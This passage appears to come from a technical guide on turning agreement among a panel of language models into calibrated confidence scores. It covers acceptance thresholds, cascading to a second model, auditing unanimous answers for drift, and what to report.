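A new calibration map usually requires reconsidering the threshold. Dey and colleagues note that recalibration can change which answers a fixed threshold accepts, even when the ranking stays the same. If refitting lowered the confidence of unanimous answers from 0.90 to 0.86, a threshold of 0.87 would go from accepting about half of all answers to accepting none.

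### Accepting answers and asking more models

On MATH-500, Liu's panel of four models gave these results:

| Answers accepted | Coverage | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 95.6% | about 22 |
| At least three of four models agree | 94.2% | 98.5% | about 7 |
| Unanimous | 85.0% | 99.5% | about 2 |

Requiring unanimity instead of a three-quarters majority withholds another 46 answers and avoids about five errors. This is worthwhile if avoiding one error is worth more than about nine reviews and the reviewer catches every mistake. Stricter thresholds work well here because few of the errors are unanimous. On MMLU-Pro, many errors are unanimous, and a panel of four can't filter them out because it has no threshold above unanimity.

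Liu also tested an arrangement that uses fewer model calls. Two models answer every question, and the other two answer only if the first two disagree. On MATH-500 the first two disagreed on 11% of the questions, so the average was 2.22 calls per question instead of four. Accuracy was 95.6%, the same as for the full panel, compared with 92.0% for the first two models alone. On GPQA the first two disagreed on 70% of the questions, and the average rose to 3.40 calls.

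The matching accuracy is not very surprising, because once two of four models agree, the other two can at most tie with them. The final answer can therefore differ from the full panel's only through the tie-breaking rule. This arrangement does save model calls, but its map from agreement to confidence needs a separate level for answers that only two models have checked.

#### When agreement saves work and when it misleads

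Ding's early-stopping rule also supports using agreement to save computation, since it used 60% fewer samples without adding errors. For GPT-4.1 mini reasoning in steps, the saving was 82%. The plurality answer was wrong 60.3% of the time with or without early stopping, so agreement predicted that more samples would not change the answer, but it did not predict that the answer was right.

Agreement did much worse at deciding which model should answer. Ding simulated a system that kept a cheaper model's answer when its samples agreed and otherwise used a more expensive model:

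| Policy | Accuracy of the plurality answer |
|---|---|
| Always GPT-4.1 nano | 0.30 |
| Always GPT-4.1 mini | 0.40 |
| Always GPT-4.1 | 0.33 |
| Choosing at random | 0.30–0.34 |
| Choosing by agreement | 0.30–0.36 |
| Always choosing a model that is right, if there is one | 0.44 |

Ding labels these results as GPQA, but they match the models' averages over GPQA and AIME. Choosing a model by agreement did slightly better than choosing at random and worse than always using the mid-sized model, mainly because the most expensive model was no more accurate, so sending it the hard questions could not help much. Even perfect choices would have gained only four points over GPT-4.1 mini.

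Sending uncertain cases to a second model worked better for Li and colleagues, because GPT-6 was more accurate than JEV where JEV was unsure. On items where JEV's confidence was below 0.9, GPT-6 was right 75.0% of the time and JEV 67.7%. On the rest, they were almost equally accurate. With a threshold fixed in advance, the combined system sent 31% of 1,610 new comparisons to GPT-6 and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. JEV's confidence is one model's stated probability, not a vote share, but anyone using a panel's agreement to decide where questions go should likewise check first that the second model does better on the questions it would receive.

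### Auditing a map in use

People normally review the answers the panel disagrees on, so errors in unanimous answers can go unnoticed for months. A random sample of unanimous answers should therefore go to a reviewer who does not see the panel's answer first. User complaints can't replace this review, because people rarely report right answers.

A reviewer might check 50 of the invented panel's unanimous answers each month. If the error rate is still 10%, the reviewer will find about five errors on average and ten or more in only about 2.5% of months, so ten is a reasonable trigger for investigation. If the rate has doubled to 20%, there is a 56% chance of reaching the trigger in a given month and an 80% chance of reaching it at least once in two months.

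Very accurate panels need much more checking because their errors are rare. If 1% of unanimous answers are wrong, a full year of such checks would find about six errors, or 12 if the rate doubled. Dey and colleagues describe a method that can reduce the number of labels needed by using them to correct the average error of a model that predicts whether answers are correct. If the model's average prediction is 0.93 but its predictions for the labelled answers are 0.04 too high on average, the corrected estimate is 0.89. The method helps little if the model misses the same errors as the panel.

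Some signs of drift need no labels:

- The share of unanimous answers changes. For the invented panel, a fall from 52% to 44% over 500 questions is more than three standard errors.
- The mix of subjects, question lengths or answer formats changes.
- More replies are unreadable, or ties become more common.
- The panel gives different answers to a fixed set of old questions, which suggests that a provider has changed a model.

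Accuracy can change even when agreement is stable. In Dooskin's study, the panel was unanimous on 27.8% of the development tests and 30.3% of the held-back ones, but kappa fell below zero. Two separate runs gave the same answer on all 31 tests where both were unanimous.

If the model, prompt, subject or rule for matching answers changes, or an audit reaches its trigger, the map from agreement to confidence should be tested again before it is used, and refitted if it fails. The refit should include fresh labels, because a sample that set off the trigger is likely to contain more errors than usual by chance, and fitting to that sample alone would overcorrect. Until the new map is ready, sending more unanimous answers to review lets fewer errors through.

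### What to report

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) distinguishes the probability of failure, the rate of failures over time and their expected severity. A calibrated vote share estimates only the first. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) explains that wrong accepted answers can be counted as a share of all questions or of accepted answers. If the invented panel accepts only unanimous answers, it accepts 26 wrong ones, which is 5.2% of the 500 questions but 10% of the 260 accepted answers. Reporting only the 5.2% figure could mislead someone who acts on the accepted answers.

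A useful report of panel confidence scores would include:

- the exact model versions, prompts and sampling settings, and whether the models saw one another's answers;
- the rules for matching answers, breaking ties and counting unreadable replies;
- the source and dates of the resolved questions, the number of unrelated groups, and how people checked the answer key;
- the number of right and wrong answers at each agreement level, with intervals and a breakdown by subject;
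- the Brier score or log loss beside that of a constant score, and the number of bins behind any ECE;
- the threshold, when and how someone chose it, the coverage, and both error rates;
- the date and results of the latest audit.

Dooskin's paper labels each claim as confirmed by a planned test, found by exploring the data, or undecided because the test was too small. It also lists the experiments that failed. For the invented panel, an entry might read: "Of 260 unanimous answers, 234 were right (95% interval 86% to 93%), including 154 of 160 in arithmetic and 80 of 100 in chemistry. The split by subject was exploratory."
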